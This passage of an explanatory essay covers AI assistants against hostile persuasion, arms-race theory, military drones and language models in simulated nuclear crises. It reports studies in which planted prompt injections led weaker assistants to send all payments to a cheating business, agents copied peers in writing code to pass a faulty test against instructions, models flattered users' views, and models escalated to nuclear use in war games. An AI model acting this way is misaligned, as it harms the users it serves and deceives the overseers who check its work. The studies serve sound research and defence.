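Fridman's counterexample was the atomic bomb. Everyone knew after August 1945 that it was possible, but the Soviet Union, even with the help of spies, needed four years to test its own, largely because it had to produce the plutonium. LeCun's point that rivals reproduce what they know is possible applied to nuclear weapons too, but the United States still kept its monopoly for those four years. In AI, the scarce resource is computing power, so a rival without enough chips could know exactly how a breakthrough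 works and still be unable to copy it.

Even a short lead in persuasion can be long enough to matter. If a government had a three-month lead, like AlphaGo's, and used it in the last six weeks before an election, people would have voted before anyone's assistant caught up.

A better reply to Fridman than LeCun's is that a lead in general capability has so far given little advantage in persuasion. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, much more computing power made a model only slightly more persuasive, whereas the first atomic bomb was thousands of times as powerful as the largest conventional bombs. Nothing in the experiments comes close to the system Fridman asked about, which could convince anyone of anything. If somebody did build one, how quickly others copied it would matter a great deal.

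### Recognising a hostile message

LeCun imagines the assistant checking whether a message is a scam and whether it is true. Detecting scams is easier, because a scam usually has to include a request for money, a password or a click, and the assistant can check whether the sender's address on a message supposedly from a bank really belongs to that bank.

*Debating Technology* includes LeCun's figures on a related task, detecting hate speech on Meta's platforms. Software automatically took down 20% to 25% of it in late 2017 and 96% a few years later, thanks to better language models. But Meta's published figures of this kind count only the hate speech the company acted on, so they leave out posts that both the software and users missed.

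LeCun added that the software probably went too far and removed a lot of legitimate content. As with the drone looking for trucks, the result depends on a threshold. A lower threshold catches more hate speech but also more ordinary argument. Meta lowered its thresholds in countries close to violence or an election, and later decided to raise them elsewhere. An assistant would have to set a threshold for each user, who would soon notice missing messages from friends but might never notice the propaganda that got through. LeCun said disinformation is a "much more difficult problem" than toxic content.

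*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, tested how well AI assistants withstand deception in a simulated market. Each assistant had to find a restaurant or building contractor that met its customer's needs at the lowest price. The researchers then gave some businesses deceptive descriptions, with invented awards, invented customer reviews or scare stories about competitors. Other descriptions contained planted instructions, a technique called prompt injection. This can work because a language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it reads as text, and may mistake the material for instructions.

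The strongest models mostly resisted the tricks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did well, although a forceful planted instruction sometimes misled Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models did much worse, and planted instructions often led them to send all their payments to the cheating business. The small open-weight models also paid more to businesses with fake awards and reviews. These models are now old, and today's cheap ones are probably more robust. The results fit LeCun's view that more capable AI gives better protection, but they also mean that people with the cheapest assistants had the least protection.

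The best models had a weakness that could hurt users even when no business cheated. Assistants accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. Sonnet 4.5, which was good at ignoring fake awards, always took the first offer in some conditions. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by lying, and someone who wanted to confuse an assistant could bury the good option under many honest but irrelevant ones.

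LeCun's question about truth is harder, because the assistant usually has to consult other sources, and an attacker can write some of them. For example, an assistant that looked up the fake Russian research institute's sovereignty index would have found what looked like a real publisher. Anyone can publish web pages for assistants to find, and an attacker needs fewer of them on a rarely discussed subject, because there are few other pages about it.

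Fact-checking would also miss some hostile messages. The operators in China who posed as Americans worried about electricity bills included links to genuine news stories in their posts. To catch them, an assistant would have to work out who wrote the posts, which takes account and device data that social media companies have and personal assistants don't.

### One miss in a thousand

Even a very good filter fails eventually if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose an assistant misses one hostile message in a thousand, and the attacker makes 1,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for the next, the chance that the assistant blocks them all is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore about 63%.

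If an assistant misses a fraction *p* of hostile messages, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a miss rate of 0.1%, that chance is 9.5% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 5,000. To keep the risk at 1% over 1,000 attempts, the assistant could miss only about one message in 100,000.

How bad this is depends on how much harm a single success can do. A voter who reads one propaganda post instead of a thousand is very well protected, since a single post changes few minds and its effect fades. But one planted instruction could be enough to make an assistant with access to its user's email and bank account send the money away. A filter that is excellent against propaganda can therefore be inadequate against theft. A sensible defence against theft combines the filter with limits on what the assistant may do without asking,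 as when a Dot waits for approval before requesting a refund.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If an attacker sends 1,000 copies of the same message, an assistant that blocks the first will probably block the rest, and the risk stays close to 0.1%. Attackers therefore vary their messages, and AI has made this easy. If the assistant runs on an open-weight model, an attacker can also download the model, test messages on it in private until one works, and then send only that one. With a closed model, the attacker has to test messages through an account that the company can monitor and close.

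A second check can help a lot if it is different from the first. If two assistants each missed one message in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, both would miss the same message only one time in a million. Over 1,000 attempts, the attacker's chance of getting at least one message through would fall from 63% with one assistant to 0.1% with two. Running the same model twice would help much less, because it would tend to make the same mistake both times.

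### Why identical assistants fail together

The same reasoning applies to a whole population. If everyone in a country uses the same assistant and an attacker sends each person 1,000 varied messages, there is a 63% chance that some message gets past the assistant, and therefore past everyone's. If people are instead evenly divided between ten assistants with unrelated weaknesses, each assistant still has a 63% chance of missing at least one message, but the chance that all ten do is 0.63^10, or about 1%.

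Diversity among assistants makes it less common for everyone to fall for the same trick at once, although an attacker reaches 63% of the population on average with or without it. This matters in an election, where one trick that works on every voter is far more dangerous than ten that each work on some. Diversity also leaves some people whose assistants caught the message and who can warn the others.

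This adds a security argument to LeCun's political case for many assistants. He bases the political case partly on his view that no AI system can seem unbiased to everyone, so, as he told Fridman, "the only solution that I see is diversity".

But in *Debating Technology* LeCun also expects open models to become "the substrate for the entire industry". A thousand assistants that speak different languages and hold different opinions could all be adaptations of the same few models, and a planted instruction that works on one of those models may work on most of the assistants built on it. Developers would have to train assistants separately from scratch to keep them from sharing weaknesses, and very few organisations can afford to do that.

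Fridman also raised the concern that separate models for left-wing and right-wing voters may divide them further. LeCun replied that all assistants should share a minimum set of guardrails, with each community adding its own on top. An assistant adjusted to its user's politics might also filter the other side's propaganda well but do poorly with propaganda from the user's own side, which is probably what a clever attacker would send.

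Assistants can lose their independence by watching one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. In the basic set-up, agents had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. When agents worked alone, 7% broke this rule, compared with 94% when a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result.

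Catching cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that could see a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Vaid also placed one persistently cheating agent in each of several 256-agent networks, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Three rounds later, 30% of the agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

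Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test instead of copying in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A network that includes such models should be harder to corrupt, which favours mixing models from different makers. The result doesn't justify everyone switching to Claude, because which model is safest can depend on the setting. Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

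These agents were writing code, and nobody was trying to persuade them. The experiments still bear on LeCun's plan because personal assistants would gain a lot from sharing information, such as lists of known scams. But assistants can also learn from one another what to let through, so an attacker who gets a message marked as safe in a shared list might not have to deceive the other assistants.

### Whose side the assistant is on

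LeCun told Fridman that everyone would be like the boss of a staff of "super smart virtual people", and that he had enjoyed managing people cleverer than himself. Such a boss can't check all the staff's work, so he has to trust them. The employees in Anthropic's market couldn't tell a good agent from a weaker one even when they could see the prices. A user would find it even harder to notice if an assistant had left something out of the day's news.

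Advertising gives a provider a reason to let that happen. Many people will not pay for an assistant, so a provider that offers one free has to earn money from somebody else, such as a shop that wants to sell to them. Since the assistants in the Microsoft study nearly always took an early offer, a provider could favour a paying shop just by delivering its offer first. The assistant would not have to lie, and it might follow its user's instructions perfectly. Anthropic raises a related worry that sellers could learn to compete for the attention of AI agents, as websites now compete for people's attention, without making buyers any better off.

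The provider also decides which model answers. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, the system passed about 8% of the tasks to the older Claude Opus 4.8 because a safety filter had flagged them, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. There are good reasons for such a filter, but a request to examine a suspicious file can look much like a request to make one, so a user might get the weaker model during an attack. Customers also lost all access to Fable 5 for a time before Anthropic restored it. Anyone who relied on it to screen their messages would have had to find a replacement or do without.

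A government could also pressure a provider, and a provider with political aims of its own would not need any pressure. LeCun's remedy is an open model that the user or a trusted group controls. But the open model GLM-5.2 scores 19 points below Fable 5.1, and a model small enough for a home computer would probably score even lower. LeCun's argument requires an assistant that is as capable as the attacker's system and works only for its user, but people may have to choose between the two.

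Even a provider with no such motives can produce an assistant that tells its user what the user wants to hear. Developers train language models to write the answers that human evaluators prefer, and Vaid notes, citing earlier research, that models tend to agree with their users' views as a result. When a hostile message confirms what a user already believes, the user wants it to be true and the assistant tends to agree. Asking "Is this true?" is safer than asking "This is true, isn't it?", but people who are already convinced are less likely to ask at all.

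## When competition becomes an arms race

In a security dilemma, steps one side takes to defend itself make the other side less secure, so the other side responds in kind. A better spam filter threatens only spammers, but states can seldom defend themselves without threatening other states. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed it to keep shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid Germany's coast and cut off its colonies, whatever the British government intended. Germany's growing fleet alarmed Britain in turn.

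### Arms races, modernisation and commercial rivalry

*The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) uses "arms race" to mean a lasting rivalry in which two hostile powers compete to acquire weapons. An army that buys self-driving lorries because it cannot recruit enough drivers is only modernising, since it would do the same without a rival. Companies that sell AI assistants do react to one another, but their customers get cheaper or better products as a result.

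In practice it is hard to tell an arms race from modernisation, because a government that wants money for weapons will usually name a rival either way. Before 1914 Britain had an unusually explicit policy of keeping a fleet as large as the next two largest combined, so a new German battleship could cause Britain to build another.

### The security dilemma as a game

Game theorists describe the dilemma with payoff tables. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to build a new weapon or hold back. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would most like to be the only one with the weapon:

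| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A does better by arming, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If B arms, A still does better by arming, because it gets 2 instead of 1. B reasons the same way, so both arm and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

In a stag hunt, each state's first choice is for nobody to have the weapon. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them could leave to chase a rabbit.

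| Stag hunt | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A arms only if it fears that B will. If the numbers are treated as values and *p* is the probability A assigns to B holding back, then holding back is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to A and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A should hold back if *p* is more than one half. If being caught unarmed would be a catastrophe, worth −9 instead of 1, A would have to be about 92% sure that B would hold back. Jervis considers this fear of being exploited the main force behind the security dilemma. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States could survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly be a catastrophe.

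Reassurance works in a stag hunt. Inspections help because they let each state see that the other has held back. It also helps if a state can survive a nasty surprise, since it can then wait and see. Jervis notes that after the Napoleonic Wars Britain, as an island, could ignore minor trouble on the Continent, while Austria, with strong neighbours on every side, felt it had to intervene early.

Reassurance alone fails in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state does best by arming even when it is certain its rival will hold back. The remedy is to change the payoffs, for instance by penalizing cheating, or to make the states choose repeatedly. Suppose they choose every year, and each arms permanently once it sees the other arm. If both hold back, each gets 3 a year, while a state that cheats gets 4 in the first year and 2 in every later year. If a state values each year's payoff at a fraction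 *d* of the previous year's, holding back is at least as good as cheating when 3/(1 − *d*) is at least 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), so *d* must be at least 0.5. If the rival takes an extra year to notice, the cheat gets 4 for two years, and *d* must be at least 0.71. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) derives a general condition of this kind.

Detection is a serious problem for autonomous weapons because inspectors cannot see the software setting that makes a drone wait for a person's approval, whereas they can count battleships. Jervis also argued that the security dilemma is milder when defensive postures differ from offensive ones, but a drone that can stop an armoured assault can also support one.

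Officials can also misjudge which game they are playing. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 about building a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, both would have wasted a lot of money. The army therefore recommended building, without considering the possibility that neither country would build.

### Richardson's equations

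Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to write equations for the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of an arms race has one equation for each country:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The two countries' levels of arms are *x* and *y*, and d*x*/d*t* is the rate at which *x* grows. The first country adds arms in proportion to its rival's stock (*k*) and is held back by the cost of its own (*a*). It also has a grievance (*g*) that makes it arm even if the rival has no arms. The corresponding coefficients for the second country are *l*, *b* and *h*.

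If the countries are identical, their arms stop growing when *kx* − *ax* + *g* = 0, at a level of *g*/(*a* − *k*). With *a* = 1 and *g* = 10, the level is 50 if *k* is 0.8 and 100 if *k* is 0.9, so a slightly stronger reaction doubles both stocks. If *k* is greater than 1, there is no stable level. At *k* = 1.1, each country adds 15 units a year when both have 50, and 30 units a year when both have 200. This growth never stops in the equations, but Smith notes that Richardson expected it to end in war, though it could also end in bankruptcy.

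Autonomous weapons and hostile persuasion could change all three numbers. Cheap drones lower *a*, and if *a* fell from 1 to 0.85 while *k* stayed at 0.8, the stable level would rise from 50 to 200. Armies that can copy a rival's software quickly can react more strongly, which raises *k*. Hostile persuasion could raise *g* by making two populations angrier at each other. If *g* rose from 10 to 15, the stable level would rise by half.

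Adding a third country can make a stable pair unstable. If three identical countries each react to each of the other two with *k* = 0.8, each country's total reaction is 1.6, which is more than *a*, so their arms grow without limit. This is a reason to be cautious about any model of the United States and China that leaves out Russia.

The equations have described real countries less well. Richardson took the exponential growth of military spending from 1908 to 1914 as support for his model. But Smith points out that spending could grow the same way if each country's arms industry were good at lobbying, even if no country reacted to its enemies. Surveys of later research found little evidence of stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan were the most promising case, but their pattern broke down after 1997, around the time they became nuclear powers. Richardson himself wrote that the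 equations only describe how people would behave "if they did not stop to think". The equations are most useful for showing which changes are dangerous.

### Cutting corners to win

An arms race can also make the weapons less safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build the first very powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on precautions. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

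Unlike gamblers, teams also care who else might win. A team with an enmity *e* of 0 is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what it expects the others to do.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that number is 1 or more. The table gives the probability of disaster when *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

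| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. But if capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that did not need to take risks. Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. With five teams that know no team's capability, including their own, halving enmity reduces the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%.

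More surprisingly, knowing how close the race is can make it more dangerous. If everyone can see that the leading team is 0.3 ahead of the next and that enmity is 1, the leader has to limit its safety level to 0.3. If it were any more careful, the second team would benefit from cutting its own precautions to overtake. The chance of disaster is then 70%. Neither team could make this calculation without knowing the gap between them.

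Whether this is an argument against arms inspections depends on what the inspectors reveal. It is reassuring to know that a rival has kept a promise to hold back, but in this model a leader cuts corners when it knows that the rival is three months behind. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Commercial AI has little of this secrecy anyway, since public benchmarks rank new models soon after their release.

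The model fits weapons imperfectly. It has a single winner, and only the winner's precautions matter. In reality, several armies can field autonomous drones in the same year, and any army's badly tested drones can kill people. Armies also have their own reason to test drones, because soldiers won't want to fight beside one that might attack them.

### Why the size of the contest matters

The offence-defence balance measures how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount spent on attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this balance can change as both sides spend more, even if their technology and the ratio of their spending stay the same. If they are right, the balance is not a fixed property of a weapon, though people often talk about it as one.

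Their simplest example is a search for flaws in software. A program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, the defender finds and repairs *D*, and the attacker can use only those that the defender missed. On average, the attacker is left with *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws. If the program has ten flaws, the attacker gets 1.6 when each side finds two, 2.5 when each finds five, 1.6 when each finds eight, and none when each finds all ten. Equal increases in the number of flaws each side finds therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later.

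The same thing happens on a front line. An attacker can concentrate its troops at a gap in a small army's line, but a large enough army leaves no gaps. Four conditions are enough to produce this pattern: a fully defended point holds, defenders can eventually cover every point, there are gaps until they do, and an attack that fails at every point fails overall.

Missile defence probably never reaches the stage that favours the defender. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, a ship that fires one at each incoming missile will miss, on average, one in an attack of ten and a hundred in an attack of a thousand. Firing more interceptors at each missile would help, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that any ship could fill the sky with interceptors, partly because they would interfere with one another.

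Defensive drones might manage it, because they can hover around a target, coordinate with one another and attack several intruders in turn. In a simple example, a country divides its interceptor drones equally among 100 power stations. Each interceptor can stop two attackers, and at most 200 attackers can usefully crowd around one station. If both sides have 100 drones, the attacker sends all of them to one station and 98 get through. If both have 1,000, it attacks five stations at full strength and 900 get through. If both have 10,000, every station has 100 interceptors and none get through.

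But if each interceptor stopped only one attacker, half of the 10,000 would get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is plausible but far from certain that defence against swarms will eventually win this way. Even if it does, countries would first have to pass through the dangerous middle stage, and a poor country might never get past it.

Floods of persuasive messages fit only part of this pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and similar tricks for later research, but their conditions can be applied to personal assistants. An assistant can screen every message, so it doesn't leave gaps as an army does on a long front. But if it misses a fixed share, ten times as many messages means ten times as many misses, as with the missiles. The reader's time limits the damage. Nobody can read a thousand propaganda posts a day, so a flood may do more harm by burying honest messages than by persuading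 anyone.

Planted instructions, which can make an assistant act against its user, are more like software flaws. If a limited number of tricks work on a given model and its developer keeps finding and fixing them, heavy investment by both sides should eventually favour the defender. But every new model can bring new weaknesses, and the developer then has to start finding and fixing them again.

Most theorists think an advantage for the attacker makes states less safe, because it rewards striking early. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a moderate advantage is the worst. States then need a lot of arms to deter an attack, and the wars that still break out are large. If attackers have a very strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and smaller.

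### The countermeasure cycle in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both armies began with small drones that a pilot steered by radio, and both soon learned to jam the signal. When pilots changed frequencies, the other side jammed the new ones. In 2024, Russian units began to steer some drones through a thin optical fibre that unwinds from a spool as the drone flies, and Ukraine adopted the idea too. Radio jamming doesn't affect the fibre, but the spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and the drone can fly no further than the fibre's length.

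The other answer to jamming is onboard terminal guidance, which needs no link for the last stretch of the flight. Defenders could no longer rely on jamming the signal, so they had to stop the aircraft itself. They hung nets over roads, welded cages onto vehicles, shot at drones with shotguns, and built cheap interceptor drones.

Richardson's equations capture little of this, because they count weapons and the important changes were in the kind of weapon. Smith takes a closer comparison from biology. Foxes evolve to catch rabbits and rabbits evolve to escape, and neither has to become more numerous. In biologists' "life-dinner principle", the rabbit is under more pressure to improve because it runs for its life while the fox runs only for its dinner. Ukraine, whose survival is at stake, has adapted very quickly for a country much smaller than its enemy, although Russia was the first to introduce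 the fibre on a large scale.

The front also gives some support to Garfinkel and Dafoe. Drones seem to help the defender there, because they spot any gathering of troops and make the front resemble a well-covered line. Rodriguez's guest Paul Scharre cautions, though, that the front is static for many reasons. In long-range attacks on cities, drones seem to help the attacker, who can choose where to strike while the defender has to protect a whole country.

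Russia and Ukraine both rapidly increased drone production while diplomats discussed limits. Dasdan cites this as an example of competitive pressure, but it is weak evidence for the security dilemma, in which states that would be content with the status quo arm out of fear. Russia had already invaded, and Ukraine needed drones whether or not Russia had them.

The cycle still matters for human control because jamming pushed both armies towards autonomy, even if neither wanted it for its own sake. A rule that keeps a person in charge will be hardest to defend wherever the enemy can cut the link to that person.

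### American, Chinese and Russian programmes

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the US armed forces. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a type of headquarters that directs forces from several services (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Novelly (2026) had already reported in June, in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, that a Senate committee's defence bill would create a similar command under a four-star general.

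Hegseth gave the war in Ukraine as a reason for the new command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he thinks the war shows armies need a system for adapting quickly more than they need any one type of drone. He wants to bring soldiers, engineers and companies together and move spending decisions closer to front-line units. The army, navy and other services will each set up their own command under the new one, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

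The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working version. Some of the command's powers would require new laws, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on each attack or defence than the United States does.

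The team preparing the command is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbows beat a larger French army, though Vincent points out that France eventually won the war.

The funding is less certain than the dates. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. The command's start-up money is also supposed to come from a reconciliation bill, but *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the bill's passage is in doubt.

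Some American programmes are a direct response to China. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, which officials presented as an answer to the size of China's forces. China's military writes of "intelligentised" warfare and showed large uncrewed aircraft and submarines at its parade in Beijing in September 2025. Because governments choose what to display at parades, this is better evidence of China's ambitions than of what its drones can do without a human operator.

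Russia's programme has grown out of the war. Russia makes large numbers of long-range attack drones based on an Iranian design and has created a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems, as Ukraine did in 2024. The American command would follow the same trend. These reforms spread between both enemies and friends, which suggests that armies are copying what seems to work as well as reacting to threats.

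### Is there a race at all?

Scharre told Rodriguez in October 2025 that the United States and China are "clearly not" in an AI arms race in the academic sense, which requires unusually high defence spending driven by competition. Bloomberg journalists had searched the Pentagon's budget and estimated AI's share at about 1%. Scharre said that officials call AI their first priority, but their spending suggests that their first priority is the F-35 fighter.

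He thinks the two countries are competing to adopt AI. Both can get roughly the same AI, and he estimated that the American military is at least five years behind the best available, so a lead of six to twelve months for American AI companies makes no difference to it. The advantage will go to whichever army first works out how to use the technology, as happened with tanks and aircraft.

The $50 billion request could weaken his argument about spending, since it would be about 5% of a defence budget of roughly a trillion dollars a year. But Congress may not provide the money, and much of it would buy airframes, motors and explosives, so it isn't comparable with Bloomberg's figure for AI. The equivalent share for China is hard to calculate because China publishes only broad totals.

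His account of adoption fits Hegseth's plans fairly well, since the new command is mostly a reorganisation. But competition over adoption can still produce a security dilemma. An army that learns to use drones well is more threatening than one that only owns them, and its rival will find it harder to measure that improvement than to count new ships.

Scharre worries about a race in speed. If one army lets machines decide because they are faster, its enemy may have to do the same, even if both think the machines decide badly. He compares this to stock markets, where trading programs react within milliseconds and have sometimes caused sudden crashes. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast, but two armies at war have no outside authority to stop them. Such a race could be dangerous even if the armies spend little on it.

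The term "arms race" affects policy whether or not it is accurate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines the argument, made by both politicians and AI companies, that a country must drop its safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri assumes for the sake of argument that national security is what matters, but denies that dropping the rules would improve it. His main evidence is that leads don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, which supports LeCun's claim that nobody gets far ahead. A country that gives up its safeguards may therefore gain a few months' advantage before its rivals have the same dangerous capabilities.

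Abiri also argues that good rules need not slow companies down, since they reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. He credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. The comparison is weaker for weapons, because armies don't compete for customers who might prefer safer drones.

An obvious objection to Abiri is that any delay matters more when the gap is small. If a rival is only three months behind, a country that spends four months on extra tests will lose its lead. But it would probably not stay behind for long, because the same rapid spread of technology would help it catch up. The objection is much stronger if a short lead can become permanent, as Amodei fears could happen once AI speeds up its own development.

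For today's autonomous weapons, that danger looks small. An army whose AI is already years behind the best available loses little by spending a few more months on testing, and a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle doesn't help win a war.

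## AI systems as advisers in a military crisis

AI can speed up a conflict without controlling any weapon. Decision-support systems already help armies find targets, and similar software could estimate what an enemy is about to do and recommend a response. This is most dangerous in a crisis, when two armed forces are watching each other and neither has attacked yet. If both sides rely on such software, each may have only minutes to check a recommendation before the other acts.

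### From flash crash to flash war

Suppose two navies are shadowing each other in a strait. Navy A's AI system detects that B's ships have spread out, calculates a 70% chance that they are preparing to attack, and recommends switching on the radars that guide A's missiles. An officer approves. B's system detects the radars, which navies switch on before an attack, and recommends arming B's missiles. Each recommendation may be reasonable given the data, but following it makes the crisis worse. If officers spend two minutes on a recommendation that takes 20 minutes to check properly, the navies can make ten moves in the time needed to check one.

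The race in speed that worries Paul Scharre could end in what he calls a "flash war", after stock-market flash crashes. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) mentions the 2010 crash, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the market in minutes. The comparison fits because programs that each work as designed can still cause a disaster by reacting to one another. Nobody can test the combination in advance, since rival armies, like rival trading firms, keep their software secret.

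The comparison is weaker on speed, because share prices can collapse in milliseconds, while a ship needs hours to cross a strait and a long-range nuclear missile takes about half an hour to reach another continent. In the example, an officer also approved each order and could have refused. Scharre told Rodriguez that he expects machine control to spread over several decades from missile defence to whole fronts, with commanders reduced to something like coaches on the sidelines. He expects cyberwarfare to change fastest, because attacks on computers don't have to wait for ships or fuel.

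War is also worse than the stock market because some of its losses, such as the deaths of a ship's crew, are permanent, whereas share prices recovered after the 2010 crash.

### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers have had language models play national leaders to find out whether AI advisers would escalate a crisis. Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early study in 2024, with invented countries and models of the GPT-4 generation, which are now long out of date. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models in that study escalated, some got into arms races, and in rare cases these ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

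Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-player games as the leaders of nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither model saw the other's choice until both had chosen.

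In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike. All-out nuclear attacks were much rarer. Gemini chose one deliberately. GPT-5.2 launched two, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost all four games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six out of eight when there was. An army that had tested it only in crises without a deadline would have thought it much more restrained than it was. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

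Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI found much more restraint. They asked eight models to choose from a fixed list of actions in 151 scenarios written by experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, although the models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

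The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Payne's players had many chances to use nuclear weapons in each game. An average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 decisions in total. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being to use nuclear weapons, they would be used at least once in about 47% of games (1 − 0.98<sup>31</sup>). That is half of what Payne observed. The rest probably comes from the models' reactions to each other and from the rules of the game.

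### Limiting or deploying autonomous weapons

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose what is best for both sides. Its 1,535 scenarios are structured as simple games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In one of the prisoner's dilemmas, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on lethal autonomous weapons or deploy them quickly, and a rival faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose deployment.

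Each of 15 models played against a copy of itself. They reached the best joint outcome in 61% of all cases and 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemmas, the rate ranged from 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. More capable models were not consistently more cooperative.

The models' choices depended heavily on how the games were presented. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of best joint outcomes fell by about 11 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, a game that ends in disaster if neither side gives way. When they removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the numbers, models made the self-interested choice 91% of the time. An AI adviser given a crisis as a table of gains and losses may therefore recommend a harsher response than one given a written description of the same crisis.

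The researchers also used six of the models to test five ways of encouraging cooperation. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side worked best, raising the share of best joint outcomes from 62% to 93%. Binding contracts added only three percentage points overall. In Chicken, the share of games that ended in disaster for both sides rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with an exchange of messages, because models that predicted the other side would give way often pressed on.

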